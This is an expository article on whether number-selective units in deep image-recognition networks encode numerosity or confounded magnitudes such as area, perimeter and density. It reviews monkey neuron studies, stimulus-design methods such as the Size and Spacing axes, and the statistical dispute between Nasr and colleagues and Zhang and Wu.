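# Do Neural Network Units Encode Abstract Quantities or Low-Level Image Statistics?

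## Numerosity, network units and the magnitudes that vary with number

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, as perceived without using number words or digits. Humans and many other animals, including monkeys, birds, fish and bees, have a rough sense of it. Researchers have also found this sense, or something resembling it, in artificial neural networks. Some units in networks built to recognise objects in photographs respond differently to pictures of four dots than to pictures of eight. Researchers disagree about what these units encode.

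Changing the number of objects in a picture also changes other properties of the image. *Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute* (Anobile, Cicchini and Burr, 2015) illustrates this with red apples on a table. Adding an apple increases the area covered in red, shortens the distances between apples and makes the arrangement denser. Similarly, eight dots on a screen have twice the total area and edge length of four dots of the same size, and each has less room around it within the same frame. A detector that responds more strongly to eight dots than to four may therefore be responding to area, edge length or density. Using smaller dots can keep the covered area constant, but then dot size falls as number rises, and the total edge length still grows.

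### The non-numerical magnitudes

Researchers call these properties non-numerical or continuous magnitudes. The right-hand column below shows whether and how each changes when an experimenter adds dots of the same size at random positions within a region of fixed extent.

| Magnitude | Definition | Effect of adding equal dots |
|---|---|---|
| Item size | Area or diameter of a single item, averaged over the display | None |
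| Total surface area | Summed area of all the items | Rises in proportion to number |
| Total perimeter | Summed length of all the items' edges (also "total circumference") | Rises in proportion to number |
| Convex hull | Smallest convex outline that encloses all the items, like a rubber band stretched around them | Usually grows, never shrinks |
| Field area | Region within which the items may fall, often an invisible circle | None |
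| Density | Number of items per unit of area | Rises in proportion to number |
| Spacing | Room between items, for example the area available per item | Falls |

Even if an experimenter chooses item size and field area independently of number, total surface area and density still vary with number. *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities* (Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues, 2019) used this design in a brain-imaging experiment with displays of six, ten and seventeen dots. From six dots to seventeen, total surface area rose from 0.25 to 0.71 square degrees of visual angle (a measure of size as seen from the viewer's eye) with the smallest dots, and density rose from 0.30 to 0.85 dots per square degree in the smaller field. Across all eighteen conditions, number correlated at 0.68 with total surface area and at 0.71 with density.

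Papers define density differently, so "controlled for density" can mean different things. Castaldi and colleagues counted dots per unit of area. *Spatial frequency equalization does not prevent spatial–numerical associations* divides the area of the convex hull by the total surface of the dots, a ratio that falls as dots of a given size crowd together. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, used the average distance between dots. If that average runs over all pairs, it is a poor measure of crowding, because thirty dots scattered at random over a region have about the same average pairwise distance as three dots in the same region, despite having ten times as many dots per unit of area. In Park and Huber's *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (2022), "spacing" is a technical term for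 a dimension along which field area and area per item change together while number stays fixed.

### Units, layers and tuning curves

An artificial neural network for images is a sequence of layers, each of which computes its values from those of the layer before. One element of a layer is a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The single number that results is the unit's activation, or response, to that image. With the most common function, the rectifier, the response is

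r = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b a constant. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over many labelled images, until the final layer assigns the right category to most of them.

In a convolutional network, most units receive input from only a small patch of the preceding layer. Units that share one set of weights across different positions form a feature map, which detects one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs in the image. Pooling layers then shrink the map by keeping the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood. After several convolutional and pooling layers, a single unit's response can depend on the entire image. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported number-selective units in a network that passes an image of 224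 by 224 pixels through eight convolutional and five pooling layers. Its last convolutional layer has 768 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 37,632 units.

Even a very simple unit can follow number. If a unit has the same positive weight for every pixel, and the images show equal-sized white dots on black, its response is exactly proportional to the total white area and therefore to the number of dots. The unit does not distinguish one dot from another, and its response no longer changes with number once the experimenter holds total area constant.

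A tuning curve plots a unit's average response against number, with each average taken over many images that show the same number of dots. A tuned unit's curve peaks at one number, its preferred number, and falls off on both sides. A monotonic unit's curve only rises or only falls. Neuroscientists call coding by tuned cells a "labeled-line code" and coding by monotonic cells "summation coding". In several models of number perception, monotonic units first accumulate a total, and tuned units then respond to particular values of that total.

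The distinction between monotonic and peaked responses matters to the dispute because total area, total perimeter and density all rise with number in ordinary displays. A unit that only tracks one of these magnitudes will look monotonic, so monotonic units are more readily suspected of not encoding number itself. But a unit with a peaked response may also be tracking one of them. If all the dots are the same size, a unit that responds most strongly to a certain total area will also have a preferred number.

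### From monkeys to networks

The method for testing such units comes from recordings of single neurons. Nieder, Freedman and Miller trained two monkeys to look at a display of one to five dots, wait one second, and release a lever if a later display contained the same number. They recorded from 352 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. During the first display, 131 of these neurons (37%) changed their firing rate with the number of dots. On average, a neuron fired most for one number and progressively less for numbers further from it.

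To rule out simpler cues, the experimenters added seven sets of control displays to the standard one. One set held total area equal across numbers, another held total circumference equal, and two more kept the dots uniformly close together or uniformly far apart. The other three placed the dots in a line, placed them at the corners of a polygon, or replaced them with a mixture of shapes. No single set removed every cue. In the equal-area displays, circumference and density still increased with number, and in the equal-circumference displays, area decreased. The argument therefore depended on comparing sets, since a neuron that responds to area should behave differently when area rises with number than when it falls. Only 22 of the 131 neurons showed a detectable effect of display type, either on its own or in combination with number. However, different neurons were tested with different combinations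 of sets, so the result is better evidence that the population as a whole does not follow the other magnitudes than that any single neuron ignores all of them.

Of the 131 neurons that Nieder, Freedman and Miller counted, 54 preferred one dot and 27 preferred five. About three fifths therefore peaked at an end of the one-to-five range, where a tuned curve looks like a monotonic one. Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, extended the range to thirty dots and found preferred numbers throughout it, with peaked curves for small and large numbers. They also stated the selection rule in the form that later work adopted. A neuron counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance, a test that divides the variation in a response among its possible sources, detected an effect of number but no effect of display type and no interaction between the two.

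Monotonic cells also exist, at least in one area. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, showed monkeys between 2 and 32 dots while recording from a region of the parietal lobe. Of 57 neurons, 14 fired more as number grew and 17 fired less. The displays variously controlled for the total number of lit pixels, dot size and density. Nieder (2025), in *Numerosity coding in the brain*, counts about thirty single-neuron studies that found tuned cells and identifies the 2007 study as the only one to report monotonic responses.

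Nasr and colleagues applied the procedure to a network, with the same range of one to thirty dots, similar control displays and the same statistical rule. In the monkey experiments, the animals were judging number, and when they judged wrongly, their neurons' response to the preferred number dropped to 84.8% of its usual level during the first display and to 72.1% during the delay. This links the cells to the animals' behaviour, though only by correlation. The network experiment had no direct counterpart to this result, because a network trained to name objects makes no judgments of number, and an experimenter has to add a further task before there are any errors to compare. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, found neurons with preferred numbers in monkeys that had never learned to discriminate number, so the cells themselves do not seem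 to depend on such a task.

### Weber's law and the distance and size effects

Estimates of number without counting are approximate, and their errors follow Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a perceiver can reliably detect is a constant fraction of the starting magnitude. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 12 should also only just be able to tell 20 from 24 and 50 from 60. It follows that errors become more frequent as two numbers get closer together (the distance effect), so 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 8 and 16. Errors also become more frequent as the numbers grow while the difference between them stays the same (the size effect), so 28 and 29 are harder to tell apart than 8 and 9.

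Nieder and Merten measured the fraction in their monkeys from the width of the band of numbers the animals tended to accept as a match, taking the band's edges at half the height of the performance curve. The upper edge was on average 42% above the lower one, and this percentage was roughly constant across the range. A band of that width around ten dots runs from about 8.4 to 11.9, and around twenty dots from about 16.8 to 23.8. The tuning of the neurons may explain this pattern. Cells with neighbouring preferred numbers have overlapping tuning curves, which makes neighbouring numbers easy to confuse, and the curves widen as the preferred number increases. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal ratios, the widths are nearly constant.

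Networks that reproduce this pattern resemble animals in that respect, but the pattern is weak evidence that they process number, because Weber's law also governs judgments of many continuous magnitudes. If dots have a fixed size, for example, the ratio between two total areas equals the ratio between the two numbers, so a perceiver that compared only areas would show the same distance and size effects. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, describe an experiment in which bees learned to discriminate number under a conventional procedure. Further controls revealed that the bees relied on continuous cues, even though their behaviour showed what researchers usually take as signs of numerical cognition.

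### Three claims about a unit

Reports of number units often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a response correlates with number, that it carries information about number that the known confounds do not explain, and that it represents number. A confound here is another property of the display that varies with number and could produce the response by itself.

A tuning curve from a single set of displays can establish only that a unit's response correlates with number, and a unit that just adds up white pixels can show the same correlation.

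To show that a response carries information about number beyond the confounds, an experimenter has to vary number independently of each rival magnitude or measure how much each contributes. The result applies only to the magnitudes tested. A unit whose response doesn't depend on area, perimeter or density may still follow a property that nobody varied, so each newly proposed property requires another test. A response can also depend on both number and other magnitudes. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, monkeys that compared sets of dots by number chose correctly on 88% of trials when dot size was constant, so that total area agreed with number, and on 78% when total area was uninformative. Area therefore affected their choices but could not have been the only basis for them. Human observers show a similar mixture. Gilmore, Cragg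 and colleagues (2016), in *Congruency effects in dot comparison tasks*, found that people become better at ignoring dot area with age and with longer viewing, but the influence of the convex hull stays the same.

A claim of representation goes further, because it concerns what the response stands for in the system. A response might carry information about number that no later stage uses, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. Evidence for representation would include signs that the response affects the system's judgments of number and is somewhat independent of the form in which the items appear. Researchers have already debated this point in human perception. After looking at a dense cloud of dots, people see later clouds as less numerous, and in 2008 David Burr and John Ross took this as a sign that vision registers number directly. Frank Durgin objected that the observers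 had adapted to texture density, and suggested experiments across the senses as a better test. Anobile and colleagues report later experiments that addressed this objection. A series of tones altered the apparent number of flashes, and a series of flashes in one place, which has no texture density to adapt to, altered the apparent number of dots in an array by about 30%.

Nieder concludes from such findings that experiments with dot patterns alone are a limited guide to how a brain represents number, because number applies to sounds and events in time as much as to objects in space. Some prefrontal neurons in monkeys partly meet this broader standard. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes cells tuned to the same number for dots and for pulses of sound. An image-recognition network processes only images, which narrows the possible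 tests to new kinds of object, new arrangements, and perhaps written numerals.

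## How to make images in which number varies independently of size and spacing

No two displays can differ in number and in nothing else. DeWind (2014), in *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense*, derives this limit from two identities:

total surface area = number × item area

field area = number × field area per item

Total item area equals number times average item area, and field area equals number times field area per item, which is the inverse of density. If number rises from 4 to 16, the experimenter can therefore hold either total item area or average item area constant, but not both. The same is true of field area and field area per item.

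Suppose the experimenter fixes total area at 1,600 pixels. Four circles then have an area of 400 pixels each and sixteen have 100 each, so item area falls to a quarter. Because a circle's perimeter is proportional to the square root of its area, each of the sixteen circles has half the perimeter of each of the four. There are four times as many, so total perimeter doubles, from about 284 to 567 pixels. If the experimenter fixes total perimeter instead, going from four circles to sixteen reduces each radius to a quarter, so item area falls to a sixteenth and total area to a quarter.

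These side effects are large in the displays that researchers use. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* compares five common types of display. In the type with constant total area, item area correlated at −0.89 with the logarithm of number.

### The three-set design

Any single display rule leaves some magnitude varying with number, so experimenters combine several rules. Nasr and colleagues tested the units in their object-recognition network with three stimulus sets, each following a different rule. For each set, they drew seven images of each of sixteen numbers (1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30), for a total of 336 images.

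The dots in the standard set had a radius of about 7 pixels, which varied slightly from dot to dot. In the first control set, the total dot area was 1,200 pixels at every number, and the average distance between pairs of dots stayed between 90 and 100 pixels. The second control set mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. In its images with more than four items, the convex hull was a pentagon of constant circumference.

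Nasr and colleagues describe the first control set as equal in density, but they fixed the average distance between pairs of dots, which is a poor measure of crowding. For dots scattered evenly over a disc, that distance is about 0.9 times the disc's radius, so 90 to 100 pixels corresponds to a disc about 200 to 220 pixels wide, which nearly fills the image. The rule therefore comes closer to fixing field area than density. But because total dot area is also constant, the rule roughly fixes the share of the field that the dots cover, which some papers also call density.

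| Magnitude | Standard set | Equal area and pair distance | Varied shapes, equal hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item area | Fixed on average | Falls in inverse proportion to number | No rule stated |
| Total surface area | Rises in proportion to number | Fixed | Rises if average item size stays the same |
| Total perimeter | Rises in proportion to number | Rises with the square root of number | Rises if average item size stays the same |
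| Convex hull | Usually grows | Usually grows | Fixed above four items |
| Average distance between pairs | Roughly constant | Fixed | Falls somewhat as items fill the pentagon |
| Items per unit of area | Rises | Rises roughly in proportion to number | Rises in proportion to number above four items |

Total perimeter rises with number in both the standard set and the equal-area set, but at different rates. One dot has a perimeter of about 44 pixels in the standard set and 123 in the equal-area set, while thirty dots have total perimeters of about 1,320 and 670. A unit that responded to perimeter would therefore respond differently to the same number in the two sets, so comparing responses between the sets could identify such a unit. The comparison cannot do this near eight dots, where the dots in both sets are almost the same size.

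Density, the number of items per unit of area, is harder to rule out. If the dots in the standard set can fall anywhere in the image, their density at each number is nearly the same as in the equal-area set. A unit that responded to density would therefore give similar curves for both sets. The pentagon set could reveal such a unit only if its hull enclosed a clearly different area, but the published method does not give the pentagon's size. Some of the 3,601 units that Nasr and colleagues selected with these images may therefore respond to density rather than number.

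The controls are also weakest for small numbers. A single dot has no spacing to control, and the pentagon rule does not apply to four items or fewer. Yet about two thirds of the selected units responded most strongly to one, two or four items.

### Size and Spacing

DeWind, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, replaced separate display rules with a coordinate system in which every display has a position. The method first appeared as a chapter of DeWind's dissertation. It starts from the identities above, rewritten with logarithms. If n is number, A total area and a item area, then

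n = A / a, so log n = log A − log a.

On a graph with log a on the horizontal axis and log A on the vertical axis, all displays with the same number lie on a straight line with a slope of one, and the lines for different numbers are parallel. Moving along a line increases log A and log a by the same amount and leaves number unchanged. The sum log A + log a therefore marks the position along the line, and DeWind and colleagues define Size as the quantity whose logarithm is this sum. With F for field area and f for field area per item, the same reasoning gives Spacing:

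Size = A × a

Spacing = F × f

The logarithm of number is the difference between two terms and the logarithm of Size is their sum, so number and Size increase in perpendicular directions on the graph. Number and Spacing are perpendicular for the same reason. Joining the two graphs along their shared number axis gives a three-dimensional space whose axes are number, Size and Spacing. Increasing Size enlarges the dots without moving their centres, while increasing Spacing moves the centres apart without resizing the dots.

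Multiplying Size by n gives A², and dividing it by n gives a². The four original magnitudes can thus be recovered from the three coordinates:

A = √(Size × n)

a = √(Size / n)

F = √(Spacing × n)

f = √(Spacing / n)

For example, four items with an area of 100 each have a total area of 400 and a Size of 400 × 100 = 40,000. Sixteen items with the same Size have an area of √(40,000 / 16) = 50 each and a total area of √(40,000 × 16) = 800. If the four items lie in a field with an area of 10,000, the field area per item is 2,500 and Spacing is 10,000 × 2,500 = 25,000,000. At the same Spacing, the sixteen items lie in a field with an area of 20,000, or 1,250 per item.

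Keeping Size constant therefore splits the unavoidable change in area evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between item area and total area. When number quadruples, item area halves and total area doubles. Total area thus tends to rise with number even in an image set where Size and number are uncorrelated. The table shows how much each magnitude changes with number. The middle column follows from the equations for equal circles that Park tabulates in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*. The correlations in the last column follow from the same equations if the three axes vary independently and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale.

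| Magnitude | Change from 4 to 16 items at constant Size and Spacing | Correlation with number (both as logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Total surface area | × 2 | 0.71 |
| Item area | × 0.5 | −0.71 |
| Total perimeter | × 2.83 | 0.95 |
| Perimeter of one item | × 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Field area | × 2 | 0.71 |
| Field area per item | × 0.5 | −0.71 |
| Coverage (total area divided by field area) | None | 0 |
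| Apparent closeness (overall scale, as when zooming in) | None | 0 |

Total perimeter correlates strongly enough with number that their effects are hard to separate. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave people and neural networks the same images, built on these axes. Perimeter was the most influential non-numerical magnitude, but they acknowledge that this may be partly because its axis lies close to the number axis.

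Park describes an alternative that defines Size as total perimeter times the perimeter of one item. For equal circles, this product is total area multiplied by 4π, so the Size axis becomes total area. Total area's correlation with number then drops to zero, and total perimeter's drops from 0.95 to 0.71. However, total area now varies over the square of its former range. Item area remains correlated with number at −0.71 under either definition, so the choice between them depends on which quantity the experimenter most wants to rule out as an explanation.

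To make their images, DeWind and colleagues divided a fourfold range of each axis into thirteen levels, with numbers from 8 to 32. They combined seven of the numbers with seven Sizes and seven Spacings, and the other six with six of each, which gave 559 combinations. Testolin and colleagues used all 2,197 combinations of thirteen levels per axis and drew ten images of each. Sets this large are practical for networks, which can process tens of thousands of images. Nasr and colleagues matched the size of their image set to the monkey experiments, where recording time is limited.

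### Constant, incongruent and decorrelated cues

The three-set design holds a cue constant within a set. If a response still changes with number in an equal-area set, it cannot depend on total area alone. But the change could come from item area, which falls as number rises in that set, so a unit that responds more strongly to small dots will appear to prefer large numbers. Total area could also still affect the response in other displays. DeWind adds that each such test uses only a fraction of the data, and that most studies have no separate set for some magnitudes. One of these is total perimeter, which described the choices of two of his twenty adult participants better than number did.

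An experimenter can also make a cue incongruent with number, for example by giving the display with more items the smaller total area. Number and area then predict opposite responses, and a system that relied on area alone would be consistently wrong. A display is incongruent only in the magnitudes that the experimenter has reversed. If sixteen circles have half the total area of four, their total perimeter is still 41% greater. To reverse perimeter as well, the experimenter has to give the sixteen circles less than a quarter of the total area of the four.

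Failure on incongruent displays is hard to interpret. An observer whose judgment depends on log n + 0.2 log A, where n is the number of dots and A is their total area, gives number five times the weight of area. Shown 11 dots against 10, where the 10 dots have four times the total area, this observer will usually choose the 10. In base-2 logarithms, the difference in number contributes 0.14 in favour of the 11 dots, and the difference in area contributes 0.4 against them. An experimenter who saw only these trials might conclude that the observer was ignoring number.

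This problem bears on a dispute about human number perception. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013) tested seven-year-olds and adults with unusually strict controls on visual cues. Estimates of how precisely the same people perceived number differed widely between congruent and incongruent displays, and Szűcs and colleagues argued that the usual measure might reflect visual processes rather than numerical ones. DeWind replies that the measure mixed the precision of a person's sense of number with the influence of other magnitudes. When he estimated the two separately, by a regression on the three axes, precision was similar for both kinds of display. This undermines the inference from unstable scores to visual processes, though he says his experiment was not designed to test whether a dedicated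 number system exists.

The DeWind axes rely on decorrelation, in which a cue agrees with number in some images and disagrees in others, so that it does not predict number over the whole set. Every image then contributes to the estimate of every magnitude's influence, and the estimates can show that a response depends mostly on number and slightly on Size. The experimenter has to specify in advance how the influences combine, and a poor specification makes the estimates less accurate.

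A visual cue that has been decorrelated from number can't produce accurate answers by itself, but it can still shift the answer to each image. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in displays where no single visual property was informative about number. Those properties still influenced the estimates.

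Varying number independently of size and spacing also controls for cues only one at a time, whereas a network can combine them. Total area divided by average item area is exactly the number of items, even in a set of images where neither measure alone predicts number well. A unit that computed this ratio would pass any test based on single cues. Whether it would be encoding number or merely computing it from area depends partly on what "encoding number" means, so no choice of images can settle the question.

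Decorrelation can fail when an experimenter considers two magnitudes and overlooks a third. Park found this problem in a series of experiments by Sami Yousif and Frank Keil, who asked people to judge the total area of groups of shapes. They wanted to separate true area from "additive area", the summed widths and heights of the items, which for circles is proportional to total perimeter. In their first two experiments, the average difference between paired displays was similar for true area and additive area. But the difference in number correlated at −0.81 with the difference in true area and at 0.92 with the difference in additive area. Yousif and Keil concluded that people were using additive area, but an observer whose area judgments were biased towards number would also have seemed to be using it. Park's account is one possible explanation of their results, and it shows why an experimenter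 should check the correlations among all the magnitudes before running a test.

### Ranges, small dots and overlap

The three axes also need comparable ranges. Park calculates that in a later experiment by Yousif and Keil, number varied over a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1 across the displays, while Size varied over about 5.6 to 1. Park argues that human vision becomes more sensitive to whichever magnitude has varied most in recent experience. A network with fixed weights does not adapt this way during a test, but a magnitude that varies 5.6-fold can still change a unit's response far more than a number that varies 1.4-fold. If a network is trained on the dot images, the ranges may also affect what it learns. Testolin and colleagues trained their networks on such images and gave all three axes the same fourfold range so that none would be more prominent.

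The size of the image limits how wide these ranges can be. Testolin and colleagues used a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Combining their highest number with their highest Spacing requires a circular field about 196 pixels across, nearly the full width of the canvas. Their smallest dots had a radius of about 5.5 pixels, and less than 3 after the researchers halved the resolution for the networks. A wider range on any axis would have required a larger canvas or even smaller dots. Their test images started at seven dots, and DeWind's at eight, so the results may not extend to the smallest numbers, to which many of the units in Nasr and colleagues' study responded most strongly.

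Very small dots are a particular problem for image sets that equalise total area or perimeter over a wide range of numbers. If thirty dots share a total area of 1,200 pixels, each has an area of 40 pixels and a radius of 3.6. If they instead share the perimeter of a single 1,200-pixel dot, each has an area of only 1.3 pixels and can't be recognised as a circle. Rounding adds another error. DeWind rounded dot diameters to whole pixels, which is harmless for large dots, but rounding a diameter of 3.5 up to 4 increases a dot's area by 31%. When every dot in a display has the same error, the errors add up, and the display no longer has the intended total area.

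Overlapping dots merge into one shape, which reduces the number of separate objects, the total area and the total perimeter. Overlap becomes more likely as number and coverage increase, so it would distort the high end of the range most. DeWind's program therefore kept all dots at least one pixel apart and entirely inside the field. A one-pixel gap can close if software later shrinks the image to fit a network's input. Banning overlap also affects the arrangement, since large dots in a small field have less room to cluster than small dots in a large one.

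The three axes do not capture how the dots are arranged. DeWind notes that clumping changes how numerous items appear and that his model cannot account for this effect. The axes also only loosely determine the convex hull, because the dots need not reach the edge of the field, and a few randomly scattered dots usually enclose less of the field than many do. In Testolin and colleagues' networks, after one pass through the training images, the similarities between responses to different displays matched differences in convex hull (a rank correlation of 0.69) better than differences in field area (0.47).

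Total perimeter has a fixed relation to the axes only when the items are equal circles. Two circles with radii of 5 and 5 have the same total area as two with radii of 1 and 7, because 25 + 25 = 1 + 49, but the first pair's total perimeter is 25% greater. An experimenter can therefore vary perimeter while keeping number and total area the same, but the displays then differ in how uniform their items are in size. Park objects to another experiment by Yousif and colleagues for this reason, since people who preferred the more uniform display would have made the same choices as people who judged by additive area.

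## Selecting units by analysis of variance, and what the selection proves

Nasr and colleagues trained their object-recognition network on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The trained network chose the right category for 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs (guessing would give 0.1%). They then removed the classifying layers, showed the remaining network their 336 dot images and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. Each unit's responses fill a table of 48 cells, one for each combination of number and stimulus set, with seven responses per cell.

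### The two-way analysis of variance

The next step was to decide which units respond to number and not to the differences between the sets. A two-way analysis of variance splits each response into five parts:

response = overall average + number effect + set effect + interaction + residual

The effect of a number is the average response to that number across all three stimulus sets, minus the overall average. The effect of a stimulus set is defined the same way. The interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects, and it differs from zero when number affects the response differently in different sets. The residual is the response to one image minus the average of its cell.

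For each of the three effects, the analysis computes a ratio:

F = (sum of squares for the effect / its degrees of freedom) / (sum of squares for the residuals / their degrees of freedom)

Degrees of freedom are the number of values that can vary independently. Number has 15, set has 2, their interaction has 30 and the residuals have 288. If an effect is absent, F should be close to 1. The p value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero.

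This network always gives the same response to the same image, so the residuals come entirely from differences among the seven images in a cell, mainly in the positions of the dots. A unit that is very sensitive to dot position has large residuals, which make every other effect harder to detect.

Nasr and colleagues applied the selection rule from the monkey studies, requiring a p value below 0.01 for the number effect and no significant set effect or interaction. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020), the main critique of the study, states the second condition as a p value above 0.01.

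The interaction matters because a unit that follows area can pass the other two tests. Suppose that in a set with equal-sized dots, a unit's average response is 2 for four dots and 4 for eight, while in an equal-area set it is 3 for both numbers. Averaged over the sets, the response rises from 2.5 for four dots to 3.5 for eight, which is a number effect. Averaged over the numbers, it is 3 in each set, so there is no set effect. Only the interaction test detects that the number effect disappears when area is held constant.

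### The selected units

The 3,601 units that met the rule make up 9.6% of the layer. Of these, 1,110 preferred one item, 826 preferred two, 494 preferred four and 374 preferred six. The count falls to 19 units for twenty-two items, then rises to 133 for thirty.

In total, 1,243 units (35%) preferred one or thirty, the two ends of the range, so their responses could be monotonic. Yet Nasr and colleagues classed only 0.5% of the layer, or about 190 units, as monotonic "summation units". These units had to prefer one or thirty and have a tuning curve in which a straight line accounted for more than half of the variation. This definition excludes some monotonic responses. For example, a response proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of items, falls all the way from one to thirty, but a straight line accounts for only 46% of its variation over the sixteen numbers tested, so it would count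 as tuned. The claim that monotonic units are negligible in this network therefore depends partly on the straight-line criterion.

Nasr and colleagues averaged the tuning curves of all units with the same preferred number, producing sixteen pooled curves. On a linear number scale, these curves drop more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones. They then fitted a symmetric bell curve to each pooled curve on four scales. The fit was better on the square root (p = 0.003), cube root (p = 0.001) and logarithmic (p = 0.009) scales than on the linear one. These three compressed scales did not differ detectably from one another, so the fits do not show that the logarithmic scale is the best of them. The width of the fitted curves grew with preferred number on the linear scale (a correlation of 0.96) but showed no clear trend on the logarithmic scale (0.20, p = 0.47). Nieder and Merten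 had found the same pattern in monkey neurons.

### More images, fewer units

Zhang and Wu repeated the test with 5 to 100 images per cell instead of seven. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% at 20 images per cell and to zero at 80. They concluded that the original result came from using too few images, and that a network trained to recognise objects has no number-selective units.

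Their explanation is that 336 images are far too few for a layer of 37,632 units. But the analysis tests each unit separately, so the ratio of images to units doesn't affect whether any one test is sound. More units do produce more false positives. If no unit responded to number or to set, about 1% of them, or 376, would pass the number test by chance, and almost all of these would pass the other two tests. Nasr and colleagues found 3,601, nearly ten times as many. The 376 is only an average. Every unit responded to the same 336 images, and the 49 units of each feature map share their weights, so an unlucky batch of images could produce many false positives at once. Even so, chance on the number test probably doesn't account for most of the 3,601.

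Chance also cannot explain the fall to zero. If units responded only to random variation, about 1% of them would pass however many images the experimenter used. The most plausible explanation for a share below 1% is that larger samples revealed set effects or interactions in units that had seemed free of them. Zhang and Wu's results cannot confirm this, because they report only the share of units that pass the whole rule, not how many fail each condition.

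The second half of the rule is weak because it treats a failure to detect a set effect as proof that there is none. With fewer images, the test misses more set effects, so more units qualify. The table shows how large a true effect must be for the test to have a 50% chance of detecting it at the 0.01 level. Effect size is the variance of the effect across the 48 cells as a percentage of the residual variance. The calculation assumes normally distributed residuals with the same variance in every cell.

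| Images per cell | Number effect | Set effect | Interaction | Share of units passing, object-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 2.5% | 7% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 2.3% | About 2% |
| 80 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0 |

With seven images per cell, an interaction can be larger than the number effect and still be harder to detect, because its variance is spread over 30 degrees of freedom instead of 15. The interaction test should detect a unit driven by area, as in the example above, so the selection rule is least sensitive where the main confound is most likely to appear. The rule would still reject a unit that measured area exactly, since total area hardly varies within a cell and the residuals would be tiny. Units that are partly sensitive to area and also very sensitive to where the dots fall might wrongly pass.

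A unit might have a strong number effect, no interaction and a set effect of 1% of the residual variance, which means that its average responses in the three sets differ from their common mean by about a tenth of the standard deviation within a cell. An analysis of variance would miss the same unit's set effect 84% of the time with seven images per cell, 41% with 20, and less than 0.1% with 80.

This example also counts against Zhang and Wu. With enough images, the rule disqualifies a unit for any set effect, however small. A unit could follow number closely and still fail because it responds very slightly more to triangles than to circles. A share of zero at 80 images per cell shows that every unit in the layer is at least slightly affected by the differences between the sets. Some units could still be nearly unaffected, which is the most we could reasonably expect of a neuron.

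Two of Zhang and Wu's results limit this defence. First, most of the decline had already happened at 20 images per cell, where the test usually misses set effects much below 0.9% of the residual variance and interactions much below 2.3%. Many of the effects that disqualified units were therefore probably at least that large. They are not negligible compared with a number effect of 5%, the smallest that the original test could be expected to detect, although they might be compared with a very strong one. Second, when Zhang and Wu trained a network to classify these displays by number, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per cell. Units can therefore meet the strict standard, at least after training on displays made by the same three rules.

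### The same test on random weights

Zhang and Wu also applied the rule to the same network before training, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. Using the original number of images, they found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. This share also shrank as they added images. They took the result to show that the method leads to absurd conclusions.

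A network's random weights are fixed once drawn, so each unit computes a definite function of the image. The 12.8% share is again far above the 1% expected by chance, so many of these units do respond to number or to something that changes with it. This may be because a random mixture of rising and falling responses can have a peak. Since units can pass the test without training, passing it is no evidence that a network has learned anything about number from photographs.

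Later studies also selected a larger share of units before training than after. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) selected 16.91% of units in untrained versions of their network, averaged over 100 random initialisations, and 10.47% after training. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) used AlexNet, an older object-recognition network, and selected 7.7% of units before training and 5.7% after.

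One possible reason is that training makes units more sensitive to shape and size, so more of them fail on the set effect, but none of the three studies tests this directly. Training does seem to improve the quality of the tuning, which a count of passing units does not measure. Nasr and Nieder report that the average standard error of the normalised responses was 0.35 in the untrained network and 0.043 in the trained one, and Cho and colleagues found that an index of selectivity rose from 0.569 to 0.948.

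### The count with 600 images

Nasr and Nieder selected 10.47% of the units in their trained network, which seems to contradict Zhang and Wu's results. Nasr and Nieder used 600 images of zero to four dots, or 40 images in each of fifteen cells. In Zhang and Wu's series, the share of selected units had already dropped below about 2% by 40 images per cell.

The two figures are not directly comparable because the ability to detect a set effect depends mainly on the total number of images, not the number per cell. Spread over the 48 cells of the original design, 600 images would be only 12 or 13 per cell. That is between the number per cell in the first study, which found 9.6%, and the 20 per cell at which Zhang and Wu found 2%.

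Nasr and Nieder also added noise to the network by multiplying the output of every convolutional unit by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. They did this because an image of zero dots is plain background and always produces the same response, so the analysis would have had no variation to work with. This noise enlarges the residuals, which makes any set effect harder to detect. Object classification accuracy fell only from 49.9% to 48.6%, but that is weak evidence of how many set effects the noise concealed.

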